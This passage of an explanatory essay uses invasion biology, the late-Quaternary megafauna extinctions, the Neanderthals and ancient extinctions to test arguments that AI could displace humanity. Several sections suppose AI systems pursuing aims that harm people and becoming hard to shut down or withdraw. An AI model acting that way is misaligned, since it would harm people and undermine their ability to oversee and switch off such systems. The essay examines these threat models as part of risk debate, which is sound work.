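Newcomers may, however, have helped to wipe out the native plant-eaters, by eating them rather than competing with them. The native plant-eaters had never lived with hunters like the northern carnivores, which had more specialised teeth and perhaps larger brains, whereas the hoofed mammals arriving from the north had evolved alongside them. Carrillo and colleagues think this could be why northern plant-eaters prospered and southern ones did not, but this remains a hypothesis. Carrillo told Azar (2020) that the old account of less competitive southern mammals was "an oversimplified version of what happened."

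Clams, cats and northern mammals became well-known examples because people thought the newcomers or rivals had outcompeted other species. If anything, these cases should overstate how often competition is to blame, yet competition is a reasonably well-supported explanation only for the cats. Fossils, however, are poor evidence of competition. Liow and Quental point out that there is usually little direct evidence of how extinct species interacted, and that continent-scale studies often don't verify that the animals competed at all. Competition may therefore have played a larger part than researchers can detect, and the fossil cases don't provide a percentage for how often newcomers wipe out established species.

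### Species that people have moved

Recent invasions are easier to count. People moved most of these species, some by accident and others on purpose as livestock, pets, game or garden plants.

The best-known estimate of how often introduced species succeed is the "tens rule". In the version drawn from British records, a tenth of imported species establish self-sustaining wild populations, and a tenth of those become pests, so 1,000 imported species would produce 10 pests. Other versions add an earlier stage, in which a species must escape or be released from captivity or cultivation. If a tenth get through that stage too, 1,000 imported species would produce one pest.

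Animals with backbones do much better than this. Jeschke and Strayer (2005), in *Invasion success of vertebrates in Europe and North America*, followed vertebrates that people had moved between the two continents. About half of the introduced species established themselves, and about half of those went on to spread. Jeschke (2008), in *Across islands and continents, mammals are more successful invaders than birds*, found that both mammals and birds far exceed the tens rule worldwide. For mammals, Resilience Alliance's *Mammals better invaders than birds* gives the figures as 79% and 63%. Starting each time from 1,000 species released or escaped into the wild, the sums come out like this:

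| Rates used | Species that establish themselves | Species that become invasive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tens rule (10%, then 10%) | 100 | 10 |
| Vertebrates, Europe and North America (50%, then 50%) | 500 | 250 |
| Mammals worldwide (79%, then 63%) | 790 | about 498 |

The answer varies almost fiftyfold depending on the reference class. Even within reptiles and amphibians, *A taxonomically and geographically constrained information base* reports that over 55% of introduced frog and lizard species have established themselves in at least one place, compared with 14% of crocodile species.

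Some of these rates are probably too high. *Diversity of introduced terrestrial flatworms in the Iberian Peninsula* points out that in most cases nobody knows about the introductions that failed. A few lizards that escape and die leave no record, while people notice a population that spreads. The frog and lizard figures also count a species as a success if it took hold anywhere, which makes success look more common than it would be for any single release.

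People don't choose which species to introduce at random. Only about 5% of the native vertebrates of Europe and North America had been introduced to the other continent. In *The role of life history traits in mammalian invasion success*, Capellini, Baker and colleagues (2015) found that people are far more likely to introduce mammals that produce many offspring over a long life. Producing many offspring then helps those mammals establish themselves and spread, as does the effort people put into introducing them. The success of introduced mammals therefore partly reflects which species people chose and how hard they tried to introduce them.

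Spreading is also far from wiping out another species. In much of this research, "invasive" means only that a species has established itself and spread widely. An introduced species can hardly exterminate a native one across a region without first doing both, so the last column of the table is roughly an upper limit on the share of introductions that exterminate a native species. It doesn't limit the number of native species lost, because one invader can exterminate several.

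Governments and farmers release insects and other organisms to attack weeds, usually after testing what else they might eat. *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?* found that 8.4% of these organisms had some effect on plants they were not meant to attack, and only 0.8% did moderate to massive harm to the populations of those plants. People chose these organisms for a job, tested them and released them on purpose, and in that respect they resemble AI systems more than species that arrive by accident do. But an insect can't tell that it is being tested, and what it can digest doesn't change much after release.

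### Is there no nonhuman example?

Some critics of AI risk think extinctions of this kind offer no support for the fear of AI. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (*Noema*, 2023), four AI researchers, including Richards and Agüera y Arcas, concede that a species has sometimes driven a less intelligent one extinct. They add that the usual examples involve humans and that they are "unaware of any nonhuman example".

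Species other than humans have also driven others extinct. For example, the essay cites the theory that the spread of land plants in the Late Devonian changed the atmosphere and helped cause a mass extinction in which three quarters of species died out.

The paper's claim is narrower, since it requires the destroyer to be the more intelligent party. The ancient cats don't clearly refute it, because they are a whole family rather than one species, and nobody has shown that they were cleverer than the dogs they displaced. Rats are a better counterexample. People have carried them to many islands, where they have exterminated native birds and insects, and a rat is surely cleverer than an insect. The human role doesn't make the case any less relevant, because humans would also be the ones to bring AI into the world.

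Still, this error is minor. Richards and colleagues' main point is that intelligence does not decide such cases, and rats did not exterminate island insects by outwitting them. They list three ways one species can cause another's extinction: competing for resources, hunting or over-consumption, and changing the climate or the conditions the other species needs. They argue that none of these applies to AI "as it stands", because people supply AI with its energy, chips and networks. An AI that understood this would want to keep people alive.

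Much depends on whether AI continues to need people. Richards and colleagues accept that an AI might decide humans were superfluous if mining, shipping, power plants and chip factories all ran without them. They think this is a long way off, and that each step towards it would give people a chance to intervene. Introduced flatworms in Spain and Portugal are in a somewhat similar position, since many live only in parks, private gardens and plant nurseries. Their dependence on people limits the harm they can do while it lasts, but it does not guarantee that they will stay in those places.

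### AI as an invasive species

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) asks the reader to imagine a new species of human that does not die of old age, gets 30% faster at thinking and acting every year, and can produce adult offspring instantly for a few thousand dollars each. After ten years, its members would be nearly 14 times as fast as at the start. Hendrycks and colleagues think such a species would eventually have more influence over the future than ordinary humans, and that AI could similarly become "like an invasive species". They think humanity's only advantage is that it makes the first moves, and that competition between developers is using up that advantage.

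The thought experiment assumes much of its conclusion. People of this new species would presumably find their own food and shelter, whereas a copy of an AI system runs on a computer that someone else owns and pays for. Like the gorilla comparison, the thought experiment also takes the newcomers' drives for granted.

Some of what biologists know about invasions also applies to AI. If Carrillo and colleagues are right about predation, the South American plant-eaters suffered because they had no history with the predators that arrived. Humans likewise have no history with machines that can out-plan them, but they can study a threat and prepare for it within a few years, which no native mammal could do.

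Fast breeding and repeated introduction helped mammals to spread, and AI has similar advantages. Software copies itself far faster than any mammal breeds, and developers go to great lengths to get their systems used as widely as possible. By the standards of invasion biology, AI therefore has very good prospects of establishing itself, in the sense that it will be everywhere and hard to do without, but it could do so without displacing anyone.

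Unlike a typical invasive species, AI arrives as many systems at once, from rival developers. These systems might check one another, as competing species sometimes do, but more arrivals also mean more chances for something to go wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that each new system had a 1% chance of doing serious and lasting harm, which is the tens rule's figure for introduced species. If the chances were independent, the probability that at least one of 100 systems did such harm would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. They would not be independent, since developers train and test their systems in similar ways, and nobody has grounds for thinking that 1% is the right figure for AI. The calculation shows only that a low risk per system can still produce a high overall risk.

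The most reassuring difference is that a company can stop running an AI model on its own servers, whereas nobody can recall a breeding population of rats. Hendrycks and colleagues expect withdrawal to become harder as AI takes on work in power grids and other vital infrastructure, because people may not accept the trade-offs needed to keep the ability to switch it off. Others may object to shutting down systems they have grown attached to. Once a developer has published a model for anyone to download, it cannot get the copies back, so the decision that matters is whether to release it. Jeschke and Strayer similarly concluded that, because so many introduced vertebrates go on to spread, the effective way to control them is to introduce fewer.

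## What happened to other species when humans spread?

Modern humans (*Homo sapiens*) evolved in Africa and spread over most of the rest of the world during roughly the last 60,000 years. In that time, most of the largest land animals died out, and so did the Neanderthals. People who fear AI rely on this history more than any other because the species that spread was exceptionally intelligent. The evidence is much more recent than it is for ancient dogs and cats, so researchers can often date the bones to within a few centuries and sometimes recover DNA.

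### Which animals died out

Biologists usually define megafauna as animals above about 45 kilograms. *Megafauna extinctions in the late-Quaternary are linked to human range expansion* (Lemoine, Buitenwerf and Svenning, 2023) estimates that about half of all mammal species of that size have gone extinct in the past 120,000 years.

The biggest animals fared worst. Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues (2024), in a review called *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions*, count 57 species of megaherbivores, plant-eaters that weighed a tonne or more. Only 11 survived: three elephants, four rhinoceroses, the common hippopotamus, the giraffe and two large relatives of cattle. The other 46, or 81%, included mammoths, giant ground sloths and a giant marsupial. Very few mammals weighing between one and nine kilograms died out. The review gives this picture by region:

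| Region | Losses | Main period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sub-Saharan Africa and southern Asia | Moderate | Spread over a long time |
| Northern Eurasia | Severe | 60,000 to 5,000 years ago, varying by area |
| The Americas | More severe, including all elephant-like animals, ground sloths and native horses | From 20,000–15,000 until 7,000–5,000 years ago |
| Australia | Every land species of 50 kg or more | 60,000 to 40,000 years ago |
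| Madagascar | Nearly all the large animals | About 1,000 years ago |
| New Zealand | Nearly all the large animals | About 600 years ago |

The extinctions that occurred as humans spread were far smaller than the great mass extinctions, as Lister (2011) points out in *Fifty Thousand Years of Extinction*, though some writers call them a mass extinction too. Unlike the K–Pg extinction, they spared most life other than large land animals.

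### Humans or climate?

The climate was also changing. The last ice age reached its coldest point a little over 20,000 years ago and ended about 11,700 years ago, so in some places people and warmer weather arrived at about the same time.

Svenning and colleagues think humans were the main cause, partly because of the timing shown in the table. Australia's extinctions came tens of thousands of years before New Zealand's, and people reached Australia that much earlier. A worldwide change in climate should have affected both at about the same time. In regions where no earlier human relatives had lived, the well-dated extinctions always fall around or after the arrival of *Homo sapiens*. Losses were lightest in Africa and southern Asia, where animals had long lived beside human ancestors and may have adapted to them.

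If climate caused the extinctions, it is hard to explain why the animals survived earlier ice ages, some of them colder than the last. Relatives of the elephant had lived continuously in Europe for 18 million years, and in North America for 16 million, until roughly 10,000 years ago. Most of the lost species also came from temperate or tropical regions, so the shrinking of cold northern grassland can't explain their loss. A fungus that grows on the dung of large plant-eaters leaves spores in lake mud, and in Australia these spores became scarce about 41,000 years ago, when the climate was changing little.

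Lemoine and colleagues used statistical models to test whether the losses were better predicted by climate or by the presence and movements of humans and their relatives. Human presence and movements predicted the losses well, and climate added almost nothing. In *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change* (2014), Sandom, Faurby and colleagues had reached a similar result by comparing countries.

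Surviving species also provide evidence. If the climate had killed the missing species, the survivors might have increased once their competitors were gone. *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* (Bergman et al., 2023) estimates past population sizes for 139 living species from the differences between the two copies of the genome that an animal inherits. It finds that 91% of the species declined, the largest most of all, and that the declines became widespread between 76,000 and 32,000 years ago. It also estimates that the total number of large wild mammals fell by 92–95% over the past 50,000 years. With this method, a population that split into isolated groups can look like one that shrank, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

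These studies are not independent. Jens-Christian Svenning of Aarhus University worked on the 2014 and 2023 tests and the 2024 review, and Bergman is another author of the review. Global analyses by other groups also favour humans as the cause, but fewer independent groups agree than the number of papers suggests.

Researchers disagree about what caused the extinctions of large animals in the late Quaternary. *The state of the late Quaternary megafauna extinction debate* (2025) reviewed 360 papers and found that 23% named humans as the main cause, 23% named climate and 20% blamed both. Most of the rest named no main cause. Papers in ecology journals leaned towards humans and those in journals about the ice ages leaned towards climate, while 58% of archaeology papers took no position. These proportions measure opinion, not the strength of the evidence. The conclusions also vary with the area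 studied. Global studies overwhelmingly blame humans, as do nearly all studies of islands, whereas studies of Eurasia and the Arctic mostly blame climate. A study of one region often covers only one human arrival and one large climate shift, so it can't easily separate their effects. Global studies can compare many arrivals, but they rely on many uncertain dates.

In Alaska and the neighbouring Yukon, it is hard to tell whether large animals died out because they lost their grassland. Monteath, Gaglioti and colleagues, in *Late Pleistocene shrub expansion preceded megafauna turnover and extinctions in eastern Beringia*, found that shrubs spread across the region before the animals disappeared, as one would expect if the loss of grassland was the cause. But Svenning and colleagues cite DNA from Yukon soils that shows a steep decline in large animals before the grassland was lost.

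### New evidence from 2025 and 2026

In a study published in July 2026, Ben Potter, James Chatters and colleagues examined animal bones from 50 early archaeological sites between Alaska and South America. They concluded that the people at these sites got 83–88% of their food from megaherbivores, according to University of Alaska Fairbanks' *First Americans hunted largest game through Western Hemisphere*. When they compared the bones with the animals likely to have lived nearby, they found that mammoths and ground sloths were rare in the landscape but common in the camps, while the opposite was true of rabbits. Extinctions also seem to have moved south with the people, from about 13,300 years ago in Alaska to about 11,600 years ago in South America. Potter calls this a strong circumstantial case that hunting was a major factor, with climate change making the animals more vulnerable.

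The Clovis people made distinctive stone points in North America around 13,000 years ago. Archaeologists have found these points with the remains of mammoths or their relatives at 15 well-documented sites, and have usually assumed that people killed the animals there. Metin Eren, David Meltzer and three colleagues dispute this inference because a scavenged carcass can leave exactly the same remains, according to Popular Archaeology's *Were Clovis foragers in Late Pleistocene North America big-game hunters*. They think Clovis people probably both hunted and scavenged, but that nobody can say how often they hunted.

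Scavenging alone would not easily explain Potter's result, since rare animals leave few carcasses. But a mammoth carcass lasts longer than a rabbit's and is easier to find. Neither study settles whether people hunted heavily enough to cause extinction.

In Australia the direct evidence is weaker still. Svenning and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has found a kill site there. *Australia's First Peoples* (2025) re-examined an extinct kangaroo's shin bone, one of the few bones that researchers had taken as evidence of butchery. People had probably cut it after it had dried or fossilised, perhaps while collecting fossils.

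Humans did not cause all of Africa's losses of large herbivores. SciTechDaily's *Africa's Giant Herbivores Were Disappearing Millions of Years Before Humans* (2026) describes an analysis of 3,327 fossil records covering the past 23 million years. African megaherbivores were declining long before anyone could hunt them, because new species appeared too slowly to replace those that died out. ABC Color's *Desaparición de megaherbívoros africanos* (2026) dates the start of that decline to 7.2 million years ago. But a shortage of new species over millions of years can't explain why dozens of existing species disappeared from other continents within a few tens of thousands of years.

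Hunters' prey also became smaller in southern Africa, where most large mammals survived. *Prey size and putatively fat-rich prey decline* (Barkai, 2026) covers 71 collections of bones that people left over a quarter of a million years. Animals above 296 kg made up 84–89% of the prey by weight in the older periods, but 53% in the most recent one. People may have been depleting the largest animals, but location could also explain the change, because most of the older sites are on the coast and most of the later ones are inland.

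New Zealand is the clearest case of humans causing extinctions. Its giant flightless birds, the moa, died out within about two centuries of the first settlement, when the islands held perhaps a few thousand people and the climate was fairly stable. On the continents, many species would very probably have survived without humans, even where a changing climate had weakened them. *Destructive by nature* (Cardini, 2025) notes that the human role would still be decisive if the animals could have survived the climate change alone, as most had survived earlier changes.

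### How hunters can finish a species without meaning to

Large animals breed slowly, so a small rise in their death rate can drive them to extinction. Suppose a region holds 100,000 mammoths, and births can exceed natural deaths by at most 1% a year. If a thousand small bands of people kill 1,200 mammoths a year, or slightly more than one per band, they remove 1.2% of the population, which then shrinks by 0.2% a year.

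The rate of decline depends on whether the hunters kill fewer mammoths as the population shrinks. If the catch falls in proportion to the population, hunters still take 1.2% a year, and 100,000 × 0.998ᵗ mammoths remain after *t* years. If they keep killing 1,200 a year, they take a larger share each year.

| Years of hunting | Mammoths left if the catch stays at 1.2% | Mammoths left if the catch stays at 1,200 |
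| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 94,200 | 93,000 |
| 100 | 81,900 | 65,900 |
| 180 | 69,700 | About 80 |
| 1,000 | 13,500 | 0 |
| 3,000 | 250 | 0 |

A person who hunted for 30 years would see the mammoth population fall by 6 or 7%, and could easily mistake that for a few bad seasons. In both columns, the mammoths decline without anyone deciding to exterminate them. Even in the slower column, fewer than 100 remain after about 3,450 years, and a hard winter or a disease could then kill the rest.

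The 1% is only an illustration. Elephants in good conditions can increase several times as fast, and hunters would have to kill correspondingly more to cause a decline. A narrow margin between births and deaths makes a species vulnerable. Deer that can increase by a quarter every year would easily replace a loss of 1.2%.

The second column also assumes that hunters have enough other food when mammoths are scarce. If people had lived almost entirely on mammoths, their numbers would have fallen with the herds, which might have given the animals time to recover. But people who could also eat deer or fish could maintain their numbers and still kill a mammoth whenever they met one.

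For whole continents, the evidence fits a slower extinction better than a rapid one. Svenning and colleagues reject the "blitzkrieg" version of the human explanation, in which hunters swept through a continent and killed everything within a few centuries. In South America, the known kill sites span about 10,000 years.

### The Neanderthals

Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia for around 300,000 years and disappeared about 40,000 years ago, not long after modern humans arrived in large numbers. *On the ecological impact of prehistoric hunter-gatherers in Europe* (2025) describes Neanderthals as top carnivores that hunted even straight-tusked elephants, which were larger than any living elephant.

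The timing of the Neanderthals' disappearance suggests that modern humans caused it, but several models of how it happened differ in what advantage, if any, modern humans needed. Bostrom's remark about the off switch can be read as suggesting that they won because they were cleverer.

In *Quantifying the potential causes of Neanderthal extinction* (2020), the climate scientist Axel Timmermann simulated Neanderthals and modern humans moving through a landscape whose temperature and vegetation changed over time. The two groups competed for the same food, and a small fraction interbred, according to Popular Archaeology's *Supercomputer model simulations reveal cause of Neanderthal extinction*. Timmermann could switch climate shocks, competition and interbreeding on and off. Abrupt climate change mattered in some regions, especially northern Europe, but was not a major cause overall. The model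 produced a realistic extinction only if modern humans were considerably better than Neanderthals at exploiting scarce food, according to the abstract, reprinted on the blog Dispatches from Turtle Island (2020).

The simulation required that advantage but did not identify its source. Archaeology's *Computer Model Simulates Neanderthal Extinction Scenarios* (2020) lists Timmermann's suggestions: better hunting techniques, stronger immune systems or higher birth rates. Only the hunting techniques have much to do with intelligence, and even those could have come from tools and habits people learned from one another. Timmermann told his institute, the IBS Center for Climate Physics, that the Neanderthals' extinction was "the first major extinction caused by our own species", but it is doubtful that it was the first, because the Australian losses date to 60,000 to 40,000 years ago.

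*A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration* (Kolodny and Feldman, 2017) models the replacement of Neanderthals without giving modern humans any advantage. In the model, when a small band of either species dies out, another band takes its place, and chance determines which species it is. Either species could therefore replace the other by chance. But new bands of modern humans keep arriving from Africa, while no Neanderthals arrive from elsewhere, so modern humans eventually take over.

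In a simplified version of the model, there is room for 100 bands, all Neanderthal at first, and one arriving band of modern humans has a 1 in 100 chance that its descendants will eventually replace all the others. If 500 bands arrive over the centuries, and each has a separate chance, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99%. Real arrivals would overlap, so this is a rough guide. Kolodny and Feldman offer the model as a baseline, not as proof that the two groups were equal, and the evidence can't rule it out for a wide range of assumptions.

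*Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity* (Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues, 2019) presents models in which Neanderthals could have died out without competition from modern humans. Their populations were already small, and small populations face three dangers. Relatives mate, which makes harmful inherited traits more common. Individuals struggle to find mates or enough partners for hunting and childcare, which is called an Allee effect. And chance events, such as a run of years with few births, do more damage to a small group than to a large one. Vaesen and colleagues conclude that these dangers might have been enough to cause the extinction even if Neanderthals had matched modern humans in cognition, social life and culture. It remains unclear why Neanderthals died out when they did, since they had survived for a very long time before modern humans came.

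*Living on the edge* (2019) models the extinction of Neanderthals, who bred slowly. In this model, a fall of less than 1.5% in the survival of the youngest children led to extinction within 2,000 years, and a fall of 0.4% did so within 10,000. A deadly epidemic would have wiped them out faster than the archaeological evidence suggests. Neanderthals were also so thinly spread that disease or violence might have destroyed local groups without reaching the whole population. Slightly worse access to food over many generations fits the dates better.

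Modern humans also had children with Neanderthals. The first draft of the Neanderthal genome, in 2010, showed that people whose ancestry lies outside Africa inherited some of their DNA from Neanderthals, now usually estimated at 1% to 2%. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* (2025) describes a population of a few thousand Neanderthals. Small groups from a much larger population of modern humans repeatedly join their communities, and the Neanderthal share of the ancestry shrinks each time. This can happen without either group outcompeting or killing the other. On this account, the Neanderthals ceased to exist as a separate people but left many descendants.

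None of these models requires Neanderthals to have been less intelligent than modern humans. Timmermann's is compatible with a difference in intelligence, since cleverer people might well be better at getting food. In the others, Neanderthals disappear because of population size, migration or small differences in survival. Their disappearance is therefore poor evidence that they were less intelligent, though they may have been.

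In 2021 Krist Vaesen and two colleagues published a survey of 216 palaeoanthropologists on why the Neanderthals died out. The most widely accepted cause was demography, meaning small and poorly connected populations. Respondents were deeply divided over the roles of competition with modern humans and of the environment. A writer who cites the Neanderthals as a species that lost to a smarter one is therefore taking a side in an open dispute.

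### The great apes today

Gorillas, the source of Russell's name for the problem, are easier to study because they are still alive. The International Union for Conservation of Nature, which keeps the main global list of threatened species, classes all great apes other than humans as endangered or critically endangered. These are rounded estimates from surveys made in different years:

| Great ape | Approximate number in the wild |
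| --- | --- |
| Western gorilla | 316,000 |
| Eastern gorilla | 8,000 |
| Chimpanzee | 170,000 to 300,000 |
| Bonobo | At least 15,000 to 20,000 |
| Bornean orangutan | 100,000 |
| Sumatran orangutan | 14,000 |
| Tapanuli orangutan | Fewer than 800 |

People clear apes' forest habitat for farms, plantations, mines and timber, and they kill apes for meat or to protect crops. Disease is also a serious threat. In 2002 and 2003, Ebola killed an estimated 5,000 gorillas in one part of the Republic of the Congo. Ape populations recover slowly from these losses because a gorilla typically gives birth every four to six years and an orangutan every seven or eight.

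Leaving a species its habitat isn't enough to protect it, as the decline of Bornean orangutans shows. In 2018 Maria Voigt and colleagues estimated that Borneo had lost more than 100,000 orangutans between 1999 and 2015. Their numbers fell fastest where people had cleared the forest, but most of the losses were in forest that was still standing, and the researchers suspected that people had been killing them.

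The apes' position resembles the mammoths' in one respect. Hardly anyone who plants oil palms or sells timber wants orangutans to disappear. But people now know what is happening and can choose to stop it. Mountain gorillas in the Virunga volcanoes increased from about 250 in the early 1980s to 604 in 2016, thanks largely to patrols, veterinary care and income from tourism. This recovery also supports Russell's point, because it depended on what humans decided to do.

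### The animals that multiplied

Some species have done extremely well alongside humans, at least in numbers. There are about 1.5 billion cattle, more than 25 billion chickens and probably at least 700 million dogs alive today. Nobody has a reliable count of the world's rats, but they live almost everywhere people do. Yinon Bar-On and colleagues estimated in 2018 that livestock weigh more than ten times as much as all wild mammals combined.

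Humans found cattle useful, so they fed them, protected them from wolves and spread them over the world. AI might do the same for people if it found us useful, so it is reasonable to ask why we should compare ourselves to mammoths rather than cattle.

Cattle are a strange example of success. They descend from the aurochs, a large wild ox that people hunted and whose land they took for farming. The last known aurochs died in Poland in 1627. The same species is now extinct in the wild and very common on farms, where humans decide when each animal breeds and dies.

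Chickens show even more clearly that a species can have a vast population whose members fare badly. In 2014 Martin Zuidhof and colleagues raised meat chickens from a 1957 breeding line and a 2005 line on the same feed. At eight weeks the older line weighed about 0.9 kg and the newer one about 4.2 kg. Such rapid growth can cause lameness and heart trouble, and farmers usually slaughter the birds at around six weeks.

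Dogs are harder to judge. Many live with people who care for them, but most of the world's dogs roam freely, often with little food or veterinary care. Rats prosper because people leave waste and shelter that rats can use. People don't control how rats breed, but cities spend a lot of money poisoning them.

A population count measures how many animals exist, not whether they are healthy, free or able to influence their future. The distinction is crucial for people, because eight billion humans who lived as chickens do would be neither extinct nor in decline, but would have no say in their future.

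### What carries over to AI

The megafauna provide a reference class because researchers have a fairly complete list of large mammals, including the survivors. Severe harm was common among these mammals. But the list covers the spread of only one newcomer, humans, so the 81% loss among megaherbivores can't show how often dominant species in general do such damage. The loss rate also depends heavily on which animals are counted, since hardly any small mammals disappeared. Large animals suffered because they offered a lot of meat and bred slowly, but we can't infer from this whether humans beside AI would be in the position of the large mammals or the small ones.

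The human case answers the common objection that AI would have no reason to hate us. Mammoth hunters did not need to hate mammoths. They wanted food, and the extinctions followed from many small decisions. But the hunters wanted something the animals had, and an AI would need a comparable aim, which instrumental convergence would give it.

Some weaknesses of the species that died out don't apply to people today. Inbreeding or bad luck could wipe out a few thousand Neanderthals, but not eight billion people spread over every continent. People do share the weakness of breeding slowly.

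Most of the extinctions on the continents also took thousands of years, too long for anyone living through them to notice. People today keep records and could detect a gradual loss of influence to AI much sooner. But AI systems change within months, so we can't assume from the slow pace of the extinctions that a similar process with AI would leave time to respond. Detection alone may not be enough either, since orangutans continued to decline while researchers were counting them.

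## Is intelligence what makes a species dangerous?

The second species argument attributes humanity's power over other animals to superior cognition. We can test this by asking whether organisms without brains have caused great upheavals, whether cleverer animals generally do better than others, and whether human power came from individual intelligence.

### Cyanobacteria and the rise of oxygen

Cyanobacteria are single-celled organisms that live by photosynthesis. They use sunlight to split water and release oxygen as waste. At first, this oxygen reacted with dissolved iron in the sea and with volcanic gases, so it didn't build up. Around 2.4 billion years ago, cyanobacteria began producing oxygen faster than these reactions could remove it, and it accumulated in the air. Geologists call this the Great Oxidation Event.

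Oxygen could have poisoned other microbes, since most life had evolved without it and inside a cell it forms reactive molecules that damage proteins and DNA. It may also have killed them by cooling the planet. In 2005, Robert Kopp and colleagues proposed that oxygen set off a nearly global ice age by destroying much of the methane, a greenhouse gas that had kept the early Earth warm. Severe ice ages did occur around that time, but the dates are too uncertain to show that oxygen caused them.

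There is little direct evidence that the poisoning caused mass death, although Lynn Margulis and Dorion Sagan called it an "oxygen holocaust" in their 1986 book *Microcosmos* and popular accounts often describe it as the first mass extinction. Palaeontologists normally measure an extinction by listing the species below a boundary in the rock and checking which are missing above it. Ancient microbes rarely left fossils that anyone can assign to a species, so no such list exists for them.

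In 2025 Adrián Davín and colleagues reconstructed the family tree of bacteria and found that most of the main groups began without using oxygen and adopted it after the Great Oxidation Event. Those groups evidently survived, but a tree built from living bacteria can't show how many others disappeared.

The best chemical evidence of a die-off comes from the end of the Great Oxidation. In 2019 Malcolm Hodgskiss and colleagues inferred from the mineral barite in Canada's Belcher Islands that photosynthesis had fallen steeply around two billion years ago. They attributed the fall to a shortage of nutrients rather than to oxygen poisoning. Cyanobacteria certainly changed the conditions for all other life, and they probably killed a great many microbes, but nobody knows what proportion.

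### Land plants in the Late Devonian

Richards and colleagues cite land plants as a cause of the Late Devonian extinction, and note that many of the species that died were probably more intelligent than plants. Thomas Algeo and Stephen Scheckler set out how plants could have done this in a 1998 paper:

1. During the Devonian period, 419 to 359 million years ago, plants evolved from small, shallow-rooted forms into trees.
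2. Their roots broke up rock and helped to form deep soils, which released phosphorus and other nutrients.
3. Rivers carried the nutrients to shallow seas, where algae multiplied.
4. The algae died and sank, and the microbes that decomposed them used up the oxygen in the water.
5. Animals on and near the sea floor suffocated.

Plants also took carbon dioxide out of the air, and some of that carbon ended up buried in sediment. This could have cooled the climate and added to the losses.

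In 2022 Matthew Smart and colleagues reported pulses of phosphorus in Devonian lake beds from Greenland and Scotland, which supports the second step. But in 2020 Michael D'Antonio and colleagues argued that the evolution of land plants slowed the weathering of rock, whereas the hypothesis requires it to have sped up. Huge volcanic eruptions in Siberia could instead explain the extinction, so the plants are only a possible cause.

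Plants may also have helped cause a later extinction, the end-Triassic. Volcanic activity killed much of the forest in what is now north-western Europe, and ferns spread in its place. According to Lee (2026), in *Volcanoes Started Earth's 'Great Dying.' This Unexpected Plant Made It Worse*, scientists now think the ferns contributed to the disaster.

### Were the great extinctions sudden?

A new study casts doubt on how sudden some of these losses were. Shuzhong Shen, a palaeontologist at Nanjing University, presented it at a meeting of the Geological Society of America on 12 October 2026. The results come from a machine-learning model called OneStrata. According to *Científicos analizaron fósiles con IA y reconstruyeron las grandes extinciones* (Caruso, 2026), the data consist of about 2.85 million fossil records of 183,514 species, from 31,044 columns of rock, plus 449 high-precision dates.

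Older methods search for the sequence of species that best fits all the columns, which becomes unworkable above about 10,000 species. OneStrata uses the type of neural network behind large language models. It learns which species tend to occur together in the rock, much as a language model learns which words tend to occur together, and uses these patterns to estimate when each fossil was laid down. According to Scientific American, many earlier analyses could date changes in biodiversity only to within about ten million years. OneStrata's reconstruction has time steps of about a thousand years, though individual fossils can't be dated that precisely.

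Palaeontologists usually count five great mass extinctions. *Una inteligencia artificial ha revisado 540 millones de años de fósiles* (Parolari, 2026) describes a new reconstruction in which only two of them, the end-Ordovician 444 million years ago and the end-Permian 252 million years ago, look like sharp collapses. The Late Devonian, end-Triassic and end-Cretaceous extinctions look weaker or more gradual in the reconstruction. Parolari calls the findings preliminary.

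The end-Cretaceous result is the hardest to accept. Many rock sections show an abrupt change of animals exactly at the boundary, as Губайловский points out in *Возможно, трех из пяти массовых вымираний видов на Земле просто не было*. It is also well known that a sudden extinction can look gradual, because the last fossil found of a species is nearly always older than its last living member, so species seem to drop out one by one before the disaster. The reconstruction covers sea life, so it isn't direct evidence about dinosaurs.

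The Devonian result is easier to believe because it agrees with earlier work. In 2004 Richard Bambach and colleagues found that diversity fell in the Late Devonian and at the end of the Triassic largely because few new species were appearing. A slow decline would also fit the plant hypothesis, since forests took millions of years to spread.

Animals can also transform life on Earth gradually. According to an analysis of marine fossils described by the Florida Museum, the struggle between predators and prey from about 250 to 66 million years ago may have reshaped ocean life as much as two mass extinctions did.

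So an organism can do enormous damage without intelligence, and a threat to humanity need not come from a superior mind. This doesn't refute the second species argument, which depends on intelligence being sufficient for dominance, not necessary. But the oxygen case suggests a danger that the argument leaves out, since AI could harm people through the side effects of its growth without outwitting them. Nothing alive 2.4 billion years ago could have decided to limit the number of cyanobacteria, but Richards and colleagues reply that people do control the growth of AI, since "data centers do not build themselves".

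### What larger brains do for animals

Biologists have compared species with larger and smaller brains, allowing for body size. Brain size is a rough measure of intelligence, but it is available for thousands of species.

Larger brains seem to help birds survive. In 2005 Daniel Sol and colleagues examined more than 600 cases in which people had introduced birds to new places, and found that larger-brained species were more likely to establish themselves. They also found that these species more often invented new ways of feeding, which may be why they coped better. In 2007 Sol and colleagues reported that adults of larger-brained species die at lower rates in the wild.

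Alejandro Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues compared 474 mammal species in 2016 and found that those with larger brains were at greater risk of extinction. The effect was mostly indirect. Larger-brained mammals have longer pregnancies, smaller litters and young that take longer to wean, and this slow breeding makes it harder for their populations to recover from losses. In primates, larger brains were also directly linked to higher risk.

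The extinctions that followed the spread of humans suggest the opposite. In 2022 Jacob Dembitzer and colleagues compared 50 mammal species that died out in that period with 291 living ones. The survivors' brains were on average 53% larger, after accounting for body size and taxonomic order. Perhaps cleverer animals learned to avoid hunters or adjusted better to a changing climate. The two mammal studies don't strictly contradict each other, because one measures present risk and the other past survival, but together they show that large brains don't consistently help or harm a species.

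The disadvantage that Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues identified would not apply to AI. A more capable model may cost more to train and run, but each copy does not need years to mature.

All these studies measure how brains affect the animals that have them, whereas the second species argument is about power over others. AI Impacts illustrates this problem with elephants, which are cleverer than moths but don't dominate them. The example is a little unfair, because the argument concerns conflicts, and elephants and moths rarely want the same thing. But it still shows that intelligence gives an animal no power over others unless the animal has a way and a reason to use it.

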